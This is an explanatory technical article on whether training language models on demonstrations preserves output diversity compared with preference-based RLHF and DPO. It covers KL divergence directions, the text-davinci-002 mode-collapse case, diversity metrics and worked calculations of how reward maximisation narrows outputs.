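# Whether learning from demonstrations preserves output diversity in language model alignment

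## Demonstrations, preference pairs and the question of diversity

Alignment training turns a language model that continues text into one that answers requests the way people want. The most common methods rely on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and models often give more uniform answers after this training than before it. One proposed remedy is to train on demonstrations, which are examples of good answers. The model can imitate these directly, or its developers can infer from them what makes an answer good and train the model towards that.

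Output diversity is how much a model's answers differ across repeated samples, whether from one prompt or many. Researchers measure it in several ways, which do not always agree. Mode collapse is when a model gives a few kinds of answer far more often than they occur in a reference distribution, such as the answers a group of people would write.

### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model after pretraining on a large body of text and before any alignment training. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Sampling means drawing a token from these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating, so two runs on the same prompt can differ from the first word. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. At 1 the probabilities are unchanged, and at 0 the model always picks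 the most likely token.

Given the prompt "Write a short speech for my colleague's retirement", a base model may well continue with "She leaves on Friday and I have no idea what to say", because on the internet such a sentence often comes from someone asking for help. A demonstration pairs the prompt with one speech that shows the desired behaviour, perhaps one that opens "Maria taught me to fix the photocopier." Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the model's probability for each token of that speech, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The data doesn't mark any other speech as bad, and other speeches lose probability only because the probabilities have to add up to one.

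A preference pair for the same prompt consists of two speeches and a label. One speech tells the photocopier story, the other thanks "a valued member of the team" for her service, and a labeller marks the photocopier speech as better. The label only compares the two speeches, so both might be poor. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that such judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. This helps to explain why developers came to depend on them.

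Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns preference pairs into a training signal. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version that OpenAI used to make InstructGPT out of its base model GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors and first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts. For a further set of about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine model outputs each, so that every ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. On these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a network that gives a single score $r(x,y)$ to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices:

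$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

If the photocopier speech scores one point more than its rival, the formula predicts that labellers choose it 73% of the time. (People do disagree about such things: Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.)

The last step trains the language model $\pi$ to produce responses that score well, while penalising it for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model that came out of SFT:

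$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, defined later in this section, measures the mismatch between two distributions. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller $\beta$ gives the reward more influence. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model where the reward model is accurate and guards against collapse onto single high-reward answers.

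Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method their paper introduced, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. The best policy for any given reward is known in closed form, so one can invert the formula to compute a reward from the language model itself. The implicit reward of a response is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model and its probability under the reference model. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the model to predict the labels. In the example, training widens the gap between the implicit rewards of the two speeches. Its updates are strongest for pairs that the implicit reward still ranks incorrectly.

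Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) also starts from demonstrations, but it infers a reward under which the demonstrator's speeches are good choices and then trains the model on that reward, rather than having it copy the speeches token by token. In one common design, a second network learns to distinguish demonstrations from the model's own outputs, and the model is rewarded for outputs that the network classifies as demonstrations. Researchers in robotics and self-driving cars have long used related methods. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) brought IRL to language models in *InverseRLignment*, arguing that preference data is noisy, expensive and hard to gather when the material is private, whereas many organisations, such as hospitals and customer-service departments, already hold records of experts doing the job well.

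### Why the spread of answers matters

The loss of diversity appears across many users, and someone who needs one retirement speech may not care that the next person gets nearly the same one. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites two studies of this loss from 2024. Doshi and Hauser found that help from generative AI can improve the ratings of individual stories while making the stories more alike, and Padmakumar and He found that people who wrote essays with InstructGPT produced less varied content.

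*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves, for the case of two possible outcomes, that RLHF greatly over-represents the majority opinion when people's preferences conflict. Diversity is also lost when people are indifferent. A person who does not mind which of two synonyms appears in a sentence will use both, while the optimal RLHF policy in that analysis uses one of them nearly all the time.

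Diversity also matters on hard problems, where a user can sample many attempts and keep one that works. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten will succeed about 89% of the time. If all ten follow the same line of reasoning, the chance stays near 20%. This concern motivates *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), which treats concentration on a single solution as a pervasive problem in reinforcement learning for reasoning.

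Uniform answers are sometimes appropriate, as with an arithmetic question that has one right answer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that mode collapse can help or harm depending on the case. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) counts mode collapse as a possible safety benefit, since a model that spreads its probability too widely will often produce text that no human would write.

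### Two directions of KL divergence

The argument that demonstrations protect diversity rests on a piece of mathematics. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one distribution stands in for another, and it has a direction. For a target distribution $P$ and a model $Q$, the forward KL is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right]$$

and the reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)$, swaps the two. Forward KL averages over outputs drawn from the target, so it becomes enormous when the model gives almost no probability to something that the target produces. Reverse KL averages over the model's own outputs, so it punishes the model for producing what the target almost never does, and an output that the model never produces adds nothing to it. *An Introduction to Variational Inference* (2021) gives the standard names for these pressures,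 "zero avoiding" for forward KL and "zero forcing" for reverse KL.

Suppose that half the demonstrators write speeches of about 100 words and half write about 160, with a standard deviation of 10 words in each group, and that the model of speech length must be a single bell curve. Minimising forward KL gives a curve centred at 130 words with a standard deviation of about 32. This curve covers both groups but gives its highest probability to a length that hardly anybody wrote. Its forward KL is 0.46 (in natural logarithms), compared with 8.3 for a narrow curve fitted to only the 160-word group, which makes short speeches nearly impossible.

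Reverse KL instead favours the narrow curve, which scores 0.69 against 0.94 for the wide one, because the wide curve produces 130-word speeches that the target lacks. The narrow curve leaves out half of the demonstrators entirely, but this adds only the logarithm of 2, about 0.69, to its divergence. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) plots the same contrast for a target with two peaks, where one fitted curve spans both peaks and another fits only one. Researchers call the first behaviour mode-covering (or mass-covering) and the second mode-seeking.

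Both divergences are zero when the model and target are identical and positive otherwise. With unlimited data and perfect training, a model flexible enough to match its target exactly would therefore learn the same distribution whichever direction it minimised. The direction matters when the model can't match the target exactly, as with the single bell curve, but a large language model is far more flexible than that. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also gives a case where the usual intuition is misleading, in which the model starts with an old peak it should keep and a new one it has to move. Minimising forward KL spreads the model towards the target and takes probability from the old peak, whereas minimising reverse KL shifts the new peak and leaves the old one unchanged.

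Sun and van der Schaar show that SFT on demonstrations minimises the forward KL from the demonstrator to the model, while adversarial IRL, which uses a second network, minimises the reverse KL. RLHF also minimises a reverse KL, but its target combines the reference model with the learned reward and need not resemble any demonstrator.

### The case of text-davinci-002

The suspicion that RLHF causes mode collapse spread partly because of a mistake. In November 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus published a forum post, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, about OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When asked "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, the model replied almost every time that the question has no single answer, and it often put more than 99% probability on one next token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, whereas the older base model davinci spread its probability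 fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon became nonsense.

The post's original title ended in "due to RLHF". After hearing from several credible sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, Janus cut those words and added a correction at the top. The evidence had been public for months. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of InstructGPT, presents RLHF as the core technique but notes in a footnote that the models available to customers used a "similar but slightly different training method". OpenAI later described the method in its index of models: supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality.

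So the best-known example of collapse attributed to RLHF came from a model trained by imitation. This correction makes supervised training another possible cause of collapse, but it doesn't rule out RLHF. Janus's post also passes on an anecdote from the researcher Paul Christiano about a model that OpenAI had trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Its completions then always ended up at a wedding party. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, from February 2023, still cites mode collapse as a well-understood difference between models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning and pretrained ones.

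A second forum post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tried the integer prompt in March 2023 on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The preference for 97 was gone. Across four prompts, the post found no consistent tendency for the base model, davinci, to have higher entropy (a measure of how evenly probability is spread). Four prompts are very few, however, and one commenter objected that the measurement overlooked the relevant kind of diversity, since a model's stories can all end at a wedding even when its choice of each next word stays wide open. In that commenter's experience, text-davinci-003 was much more stubborn than the base model about what kind of poem it would write. Other commenters pointed out that davinci was the wrong baseline, since both later models descended from a different base model, code-davinci-002.

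Jan Leike, who co-wrote OpenAI's announcement, told a forum reader that the top-rated samples used for training came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If RLHF had already made some of those models' outputs less diverse, imitation may have copied that loss of diversity. The March post calls this doubtful because text-davinci-003 did not show the same collapse, but that model came later and is weak evidence about the earlier models' outputs. People outside OpenAI would need the data to settle the question.

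### Data, objective and source

The claim to test is that learning from demonstrations preserves output diversity, while learning from preferences reduces it. The usual argument is that demonstrations call for SFT, SFT minimises forward KL, and minimising forward KL makes the model cover everything the demonstrator does. The text-davinci-002 episode suggests how this argument can go wrong, because the phrase "learning from demonstrations" doesn't separate the kind of data, the objective, and who produced the responses.

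| Training | Data | Objective | Who produced the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT stage of InstructGPT | Demonstrations | Match the distribution | Hired labellers |
| text-davinci-002 | Demonstrations, including top-rated samples | Match the distribution | Labellers and earlier models |
| SFT on preferred responses only | Preference pairs, with the losing responses discarded | Match the distribution | Usually a model |
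| RLHF and DPO | Preference pairs | Maximise a reward, with a KL penalty | Usually an SFT model |
| Adversarial IRL | Demonstrations | Maximise an inferred reward | People or a model |

Developers can use preference data without maximising a reward. When Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model to serve as the reference for DPO, they trained one to imitate the preferred responses. Developers can also use demonstrations without matching their distribution, as in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), where they infer a reward from the demonstrations and can then maximise it. If a demonstrator's outputs have little diversity, a model that imitates them perfectly will have little diversity too, whichever divergence it was trained to minimise.

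Actual training runs often combine the two methods. RLHF as Ouyang and colleagues practised it begins with SFT, so a comparison between an SFT model and an RLHF model usually compares demonstrations alone with demonstrations followed by preferences. Preferences also influenced their SFT model, because they chose the final version by its score from the reward model, which was trained on preference data. They trained the SFT model for 16 passes over the demonstrations, although its fit to held-out demonstrations began to worsen after one.

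## What output diversity is and how it is measured

To compare how well training methods preserve diversity, researchers must measure how much a model's answers differ. The result depends on which answers they compare and what they count as a difference.

### One prompt or many, tokens or whole answers

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2023) compared SFT and RLHF models on two kinds of diversity. Per-input diversity is the diversity score of several outputs sampled for the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Cross-input diversity is the score of a single set containing one output for each of many prompts.

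A model can have one of these kinds of diversity without the other. Suppose a model writes retirement speeches for a hundred colleagues. If it writes a distinctive speech for each colleague but repeats that speech word for word on every new sample, its outputs vary across prompts but not within any one prompt. If it instead picks at random from five stock speeches, sixteen samples for one colleague look fairly varied, but the hundred colleagues share only five speeches.

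Diversity can also be measured over single tokens or over whole answers. Token entropy is $-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$ over the possible next tokens, usually averaged over positions in the text. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) separates token-level diversity from the diversity of the generated texts, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. For example, suppose a model's first word determines which of two 100-token speeches it gives, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and it then recites that speech without variation. Its average token entropy is below 0.007, even though the two speeches are entirely different.

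*When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) tested three versions of a model, each with a different amount of SFT, on a set of mathematics problems. Between the lightest and the moderate amount, its two measures of diversity moved in opposite directions. Token entropy fell from 0.281 to 0.184, while the gap between the share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts and the share solved in a single attempt widened from 13.7 to 15.3 percentage points. The single-attempt score also rose from 9.7% to 15.2%, so part of the wider gap may reflect skill rather than variety. With excessive SFT, both measures fell, entropy to 0.024 and the gap to 11.2 points.

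### How often two answers coincide

Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, A and B, and A comes up 60% of the time. The collision probability is the chance that two independent answers are the same:

$$C = \sum_y p(y)^2 = 0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$$

The inverse of the collision probability, $1/C$, is the effective number of answers, meaning the number of equally likely answers that would give the same collision probability. Here it is about 1.92, close to the maximum of 2. If A's share rises to 98.3%, the collision probability becomes 0.967 and the effective number falls to about 1.03. B is still possible, but a user would need about 59 samples on average to see it once.

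*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares a model $q$ with a target $p$ through the collision ratio:

$$R = \frac{C(q)}{C(p)}$$

If people give answer A 60% of the time and the model gives it 98.3% of the time, $R$ is 1.86, which indicates mode collapse. An $R$ below 1 means that the model's answers vary more than the target's, which the paper calls over-dispersion.

The ratio compares only amounts of spread, not the answers themselves. A model that gives A 40% of the time and B 60% has $R = 1$ even though it reverses the majority. A model that never gives B and instead gives a wrong answer 40% of the time also has $R = 1$. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, draw a related distinction between distributional diversity, which is statistical spread, and representational diversity, which is the presence of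 different perspectives. A model can keep its statistical spread while losing some of the viewpoints that people hold.

Long texts almost never match exactly, so researchers replace "same or different" with a similarity between 0 and 1, and $C$ becomes the average similarity of two independent answers. For computer programs, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares the trees that represent their structure. It counts the fewest insertions, deletions and relabellings that turn one tree into the other, divides by the combined number of nodes, and subtracts the result from 1. The trees for two human solutions to one contest problem each had 34 nodes and differed by two edits, which gives a similarity of $1 - 2/68$, or 0.97.

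### Wording, meaning and logic

Lexical measures compare the words themselves. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens, and the simplest distinct n-gram score divides the number of different n-grams in a set of answers by the total number. Longer answers repeat more n-grams by chance, which lowers the score. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), which both Kirk's and Karouzos's teams use, correct for length by dividing by the number of different n-grams that random draws would produce:

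$$\text{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^T\right]}$$

Here $U$ is the number of different n-grams, $T$ the total number and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. With 10,000 n-grams and a vocabulary of 100,000, the denominator is about 9,500. Self-BLEU is based on BLEU, which scores a machine translation by the n-grams it shares with human translations. Self-BLEU compares each answer with the others in the set, so a high score means low diversity.

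Both lexical measures can misjudge differences in meaning. "Maria fixed the photocopier" and "She got our old copying machine working" mean nearly the same thing but share almost no n-grams, while adding "never" to a sentence reverses its meaning and leaves most of its n-grams intact. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) tested for this weakness. Crowd workers wrote sets of responses with either similar or varied content, and the instructions encouraged them to vary their wording in both cases, so that scores based on wording would have difficulty distinguishing the two kinds of set. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) later found low agreement between measures of form, such as Self-BLEU, and measures of content, and judged the content measures more reliable.

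Semantic measures start from embeddings. A neural network turns each answer into a vector, placing texts with similar meanings close together. For $K$ answers to a prompt, the usual score is the average cosine distance between pairs:

$$D = \binom{K}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\left(1 - \cos\theta_{ij}\right)$$

Here $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the vectors of answers $i$ and $j$. A score of 0 means all the vectors point in the same direction. However, a single vector represents each whole answer, and two answers that take opposite sides on the same topic can still have similar vectors.

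The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), turns such similarities into an effective number of dissimilar answers. One arranges the similarities between all pairs of $n$ answers in a matrix, divides it by $n$ so that its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ add up to 1, and treats these eigenvalues as probabilities:

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

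The score runs from 1, when all the answers are identical, to $n$, when they are completely dissimilar (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026). Both the score and the average distance depend on the embeddings, so Karouzos and colleagues don't count agreement between them as independent confirmation.

The A/B example shows how much an effective number can depend on its formula. If similarity is 1 for the same answer and 0 otherwise, the eigenvalues are the shares of A and B. The Vendi score is then 1.96 for the 60/40 split and 1.09 for the 98.3/1.7 split, slightly above the collision-based numbers. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the score with a setting $q$, where a smaller $q$ gives rare items more influence. In this example, $q = 2$ gives the inverse collision probability, which is 1.03 for the 98.3/1.7 split, while $q = 0.1$ gives 1.76 for the same split. The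 paper recommends values of $q$ between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, and an infinite $q$, which depends only on the largest eigenvalue, for detecting duplicates.

Logical measures use a classifier that estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of answers, Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment and average the result over both orders of the pair. Their diversity score is 1 minus the mean of these values over all pairs. It is near 0 when the answers entail one another, near 1 when they are logically unrelated, and above 1 when contradiction outweighs entailment.

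A classifier that detects contradictions can pick up opposing opinions that embeddings place close together. But such classifiers learn from single sentences, so the researchers compared the first sentence of one answer with the first sentence of the other, then the second with the second, and so on. Two answers that make the same points in a different order may therefore look unrelated. A high score is also ambiguous. When one model contradicted itself across samples on questions about values, the researchers couldn't tell whether it was expressing a range of opinions or was incoherent.

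None of these scores measures the quality of the answers. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* points out that a random set of sentences can look diverse in both form and content, which is one reason some researchers measure diversity only among good answers.

### A case where the measures disagree

Karouzos and colleagues applied all these kinds of measures to Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers published the training data and the model from each stage of training. One branch, called Think, learns to write out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers scored only the final answers, with 16 samples for each prompt. The results below are for 500 prompts from WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas.

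| Measure | Base model | Final Think model |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical (EAD) | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Semantic (embedding distance) | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Vendi score (out of 16) | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| Logical (entailment and contradiction) | 1.16 | 1.12 |

Training more than tripled the diversity of the stories when measured by wording, but reduced it by 63% when measured by meaning. The researchers conclude that the trained model uses varied vocabulary and phrasing to express much the same content.

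Repetition within individual stories may also help explain the lexical rise. EAD pools the n-grams of all 16 stories, so a story that repeats its own phrases lowers the score even if it resembles none of the others. Base models are prone to such repetition, which may account for part of the low score of 0.23. The logical score hardly changed, but this is weak evidence that variety was preserved, because a sentence in one fictional story rarely entails anything in another. For someone who wants 16 different plots, the fall in semantic diversity is the most important result, though both semantic scores rely on the same embeddings.

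### Preserved relative to what

"Preserving" diversity can mean keeping as much as the base model had, as much as the demonstrator had, or as much as some human population has. Suppose people choose answer A over B 60% of the time, a base model chooses A 50% of the time, and the demonstrations come from one labeller who chooses A 90% of the time. A model that copies this labeller perfectly has a collision probability of 0.82. Its collision ratio is 1 against the demonstrator, 1.58 against people in general and 1.64 against the base model.

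The choice also affects how real models are judged. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports results from fine-tuning small models on accepted human submissions to programming contests. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-2B wrote more varied programs than people did, with a median collision ratio of 0.74. Fine-tuning raised the ratio to 0.92, so the model lost diversity compared with its starting point but moved closer to the human level. A larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, went from 0.84 to 1.00. Gemma 3 4B moved the other way, from 1.64 to 0.97, so it gained diversity by both standards.

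Some of the Qwen models' initial diversity may not have been worth keeping, because their programs only had to be valid Python to be included in the comparison, whereas the human programs all solved their problems. Only 43% of Qwen3.5-2B's outputs were valid Python before training, compared with 67% afterwards, so the two medians describe rather different selections of its output. The paper calls the starting models base models, but they had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show how their diversity compares with that of a model fresh from pretraining.

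The base model is the natural baseline for measuring what alignment training removed, and Karouzos and colleagues report diversity losses as percentages of the base model's diversity. It is less convincing as a goal, because its variety includes continuations that nobody asked for, like the complaint about having no idea what to say at a colleague's retirement. For questions of opinion, the better target is the population that the model should represent, and demonstrations provide that target only if the demonstrators resemble that population.

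### What sampling temperature does to a comparison

Sampling at temperature $T$ changes each token's probability from $p$ to a value proportional to $p^{1/T}$. If a single token decides between A and B, a temperature of 0.6 turns the 60/40 split into about 66/34 and lowers the effective number from 1.92 to 1.81. A temperature of 0.1 raises A to 98.3%, which makes the output as uniform as the collapsed model's in the earlier example, without any change in training. Comparing one model sampled at temperature 1 with another sampled at 0.6 therefore mixes the effects of training and sampling.

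A temperature of 10 would in principle reverse the change, returning a 98.3/1.7 split to 60/40. In ordinary prose, however, it would also even out the probabilities for every other choice, including those that keep a sentence grammatical, and text-davinci-002 already produced nonsense at a temperature of 1.9.

Using the same sampling settings for every model removes the most obvious distortion when comparing their diversity. Karouzos and colleagues sampled all their models at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. Compared with the base model's recommended settings of temperature 1 and top-p 0.7, these common settings lowered its semantic diversity by 11% on average and its lexical diversity by 18%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of temperature, because top-p changed too, and a higher top-p allows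 more variety while a lower temperature reduces it. On WritingPrompts, the base model scored 0.59 for semantic diversity and 0.36 for lexical diversity at its recommended settings, against the Think model's 0.20 and 0.80, so the two measures still rank the models in opposite orders.

Sampling models at the same temperature doesn't guarantee equal conditions either. In the programming experiment, every model ran at temperature 1, but other settings stayed at each model's defaults, and Qwen3.5-4B reasoned before answering while Qwen3.5-2B did not. It is therefore safer there to compare each model with its own earlier version than with other models. For survey questions, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* avoids sampling by reading the probability that the model assigns to each answer option, which is possible only when the acceptable answers fit on a short list.

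## Why maximising a preference reward narrows outputs

When 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a model trained on their choices could in principle give A 60% of the time. Under the usual RLHF objective with a common penalty strength, the highest-scoring model gives A about 98% of the time, so more data or better optimisation would not prevent this narrowing.

### The best policy for a given reward

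For a single prompt $x$, the RLHF objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

To find the best model, multiply each response's reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then divide by the total, $Z(x)$, so that the results add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Rearranging this formula gives the reward as $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting that into the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

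$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

No choice of $\pi$ changes $Z(x)$, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which means that $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes $Z(x)$ altogether:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

A difference in reward thus has an exponential effect on the odds, and a small $\beta$ magnifies it. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so values of $\beta$ are not directly comparable between systems whose rewards have different scales. The formula holds wherever the reward comes from, so a reward learned from demonstrations can narrow a model's outputs in the same way.

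### From a 60% preference to a 98% answer

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% preference for A over B implies a reward gap of $r_A - r_B = \log(0.6/0.4) = \log 1.5$, or about 0.41. If the reference model gives A and B equally often, the trained model's odds in favour of A are $1.5^{1/\beta}$.

| $\beta$ | Odds of A over B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98.3% |
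| 0.01 | $4 \times 10^{17}$ | almost exactly 100% |

At $\beta = 1$ the model reproduces the population's split only because the reference model was evenly split. If the reference model already gives A 60% of the time, the objective multiplies its odds of 1.5 by the 1.5 from the labels, and A's share rises to 69%. The objective applies this multiplier whether or not the reference already matches the population.

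Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell prove the general result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. If a share $p$ of raters prefers a response $y$ to its only rival, the optimal policy gives $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$. This is because a reward model that fits the labels perfectly reproduces $p$ through the Bradley–Terry formula, and the optimal policy then raises $p$ to the power $1/\beta$. Slocum et al. put the usual values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer one response, $\beta = 0.1$, and the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, the optimal policy gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the probability.

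Their version for more than two answers uses the share of people who like each answer best. In their example, a survey asks for the best way to reduce income inequality, and 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the reference policy gives each answer equal probability and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy would recommend a higher minimum wage 99.996% of the time, although 45% of respondents chose something else.

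Sharpening of this kind can help when disagreement comes from mistakes. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and that much of this may be random noise. If so, following the majority filters out errors. But it also filters out sincere minority views, because the calculation treats them the same way as careless labels.

Raising $\beta$ would reduce the sharpening, but it would also hold the model closer to the reference model. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that developers can't raise $\beta$ freely because the reference model is less well aligned with what people want.

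### Forward and reverse KL penalties

A model that maximises reward alone can put all its probability on one top-scoring response, even when others score equally well, as Lanchantin and colleagues observe. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the pressure to collapse to the maximisation of expected reward. The KL penalty opposes this pressure but is too weak to offset it at the usual values of $\beta$. Removing the penalty would reduce diversity further, although Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to it. A common explanation also attributes the loss to RLHF's use of reverse KL, which has a reputation for seeking out single modes.

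A sufficiently flexible model would reach the same $\pi^*$ whether training minimised the reverse or the forward KL. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) shows that RLHF training amounts to minimising the reverse KL from the model to $\pi^*$. SFT on a very large number of answers drawn from the 98.3/1.7 distribution would minimise the forward KL instead, and the resulting model would still give A 98.3% of the time.

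Using forward KL as the penalty does change the target. The optimal policy becomes

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the A/B example with an even reference, this gives A a share of 89% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 98.8% at $\beta = 0.01$. Forward KL therefore also produces a concentrated target when the penalty is weak, but far more gradually. At $\beta = 0.01$, B keeps 1.2% of the probability, whereas the reverse KL penalty leaves it less than one part in $10^{17}$.

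GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the coverage of good answers depends mainly on $\beta$, the rewards and the reference probabilities rather than on the type of KL. The A/B calculation partly supports this, since both penalties can narrow the output, but it also shows that choosing one over the other can make a large difference. The choice also mattered in 2023 experiments by Wang and colleagues, which Lanchantin and colleagues cite. Reverse KL gave the best accuracy and the worst diversity, while forward KL gave the best diversity with some loss of accuracy.

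GX-Chen and colleagues identify two common situations in which the target is narrow. The first occurs when rewards vary and the penalty is weak. With $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as commonly used, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two responses that are equally likely under the reference model more than $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other. The second occurs when all correct answers receive the same reward, as in mathematics problems that a program can check. The exponential factor is then equal for all of them, so their relative odds are the same as in the reference model. If the reference model gives one correct solution 15 times as often as another, the optimal policy does too, for any value of $\beta$.

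When a rarer response also has a higher reward, $\beta$ determines which response the trained policy favours. In one simulation, the common response has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 under the reference policy, and the rare one has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of about −5.95. The two become equally likely at $\beta = 0.25/1.9$, or about 0.13. The trained policy favoured the common response at $\beta = 0.15$ and the rare one at $\beta = 0.10$.

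Whether the equal-reward case counts as mode collapse depends on the baseline. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution diverse only if every high-reward response has a high probability, and a 15-to-1 split doesn't meet that definition. Compared with the reference model, however, the optimal policy has removed only wrong answers and is just as diverse among the correct ones.

Their experiment with a real language model showed more narrowing than this theory predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. The optimal policy would keep the model's original odds between the two numbers. Across a range of $\beta$ values and random seeds, all but one of the standard runs ended up producing only one number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured, but the optimal-policy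 formula cannot explain why some settled on 2. The training process probably contributed. If a model happens to sample one number more often early on, it gets more training in producing that number correctly, and the advantage can grow.

### How labellers' judgements add to the effect

The equal-reward case assumes that labellers really do rate equally good answers equally. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this leads labellers to favour typical responses, a tendency they call typicality bias. They model the reward as

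$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + w \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real usefulness, $\epsilon$ is noise and $w$ is the weight that labellers give to typicality. The probability of a response under a base model serves as the measure of how typical it is. Putting this reward into the optimal-policy formula gives

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{1 + w/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

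Among equally useful responses, the bias works like a low sampling temperature applied to whole responses. Suppose A and B are equally useful, and the reference model gives A 60% of the time and B the other 40%. If $w = 0$, the split stays at 60/40. If $w = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 6.7 and A's share rises to about 94%.

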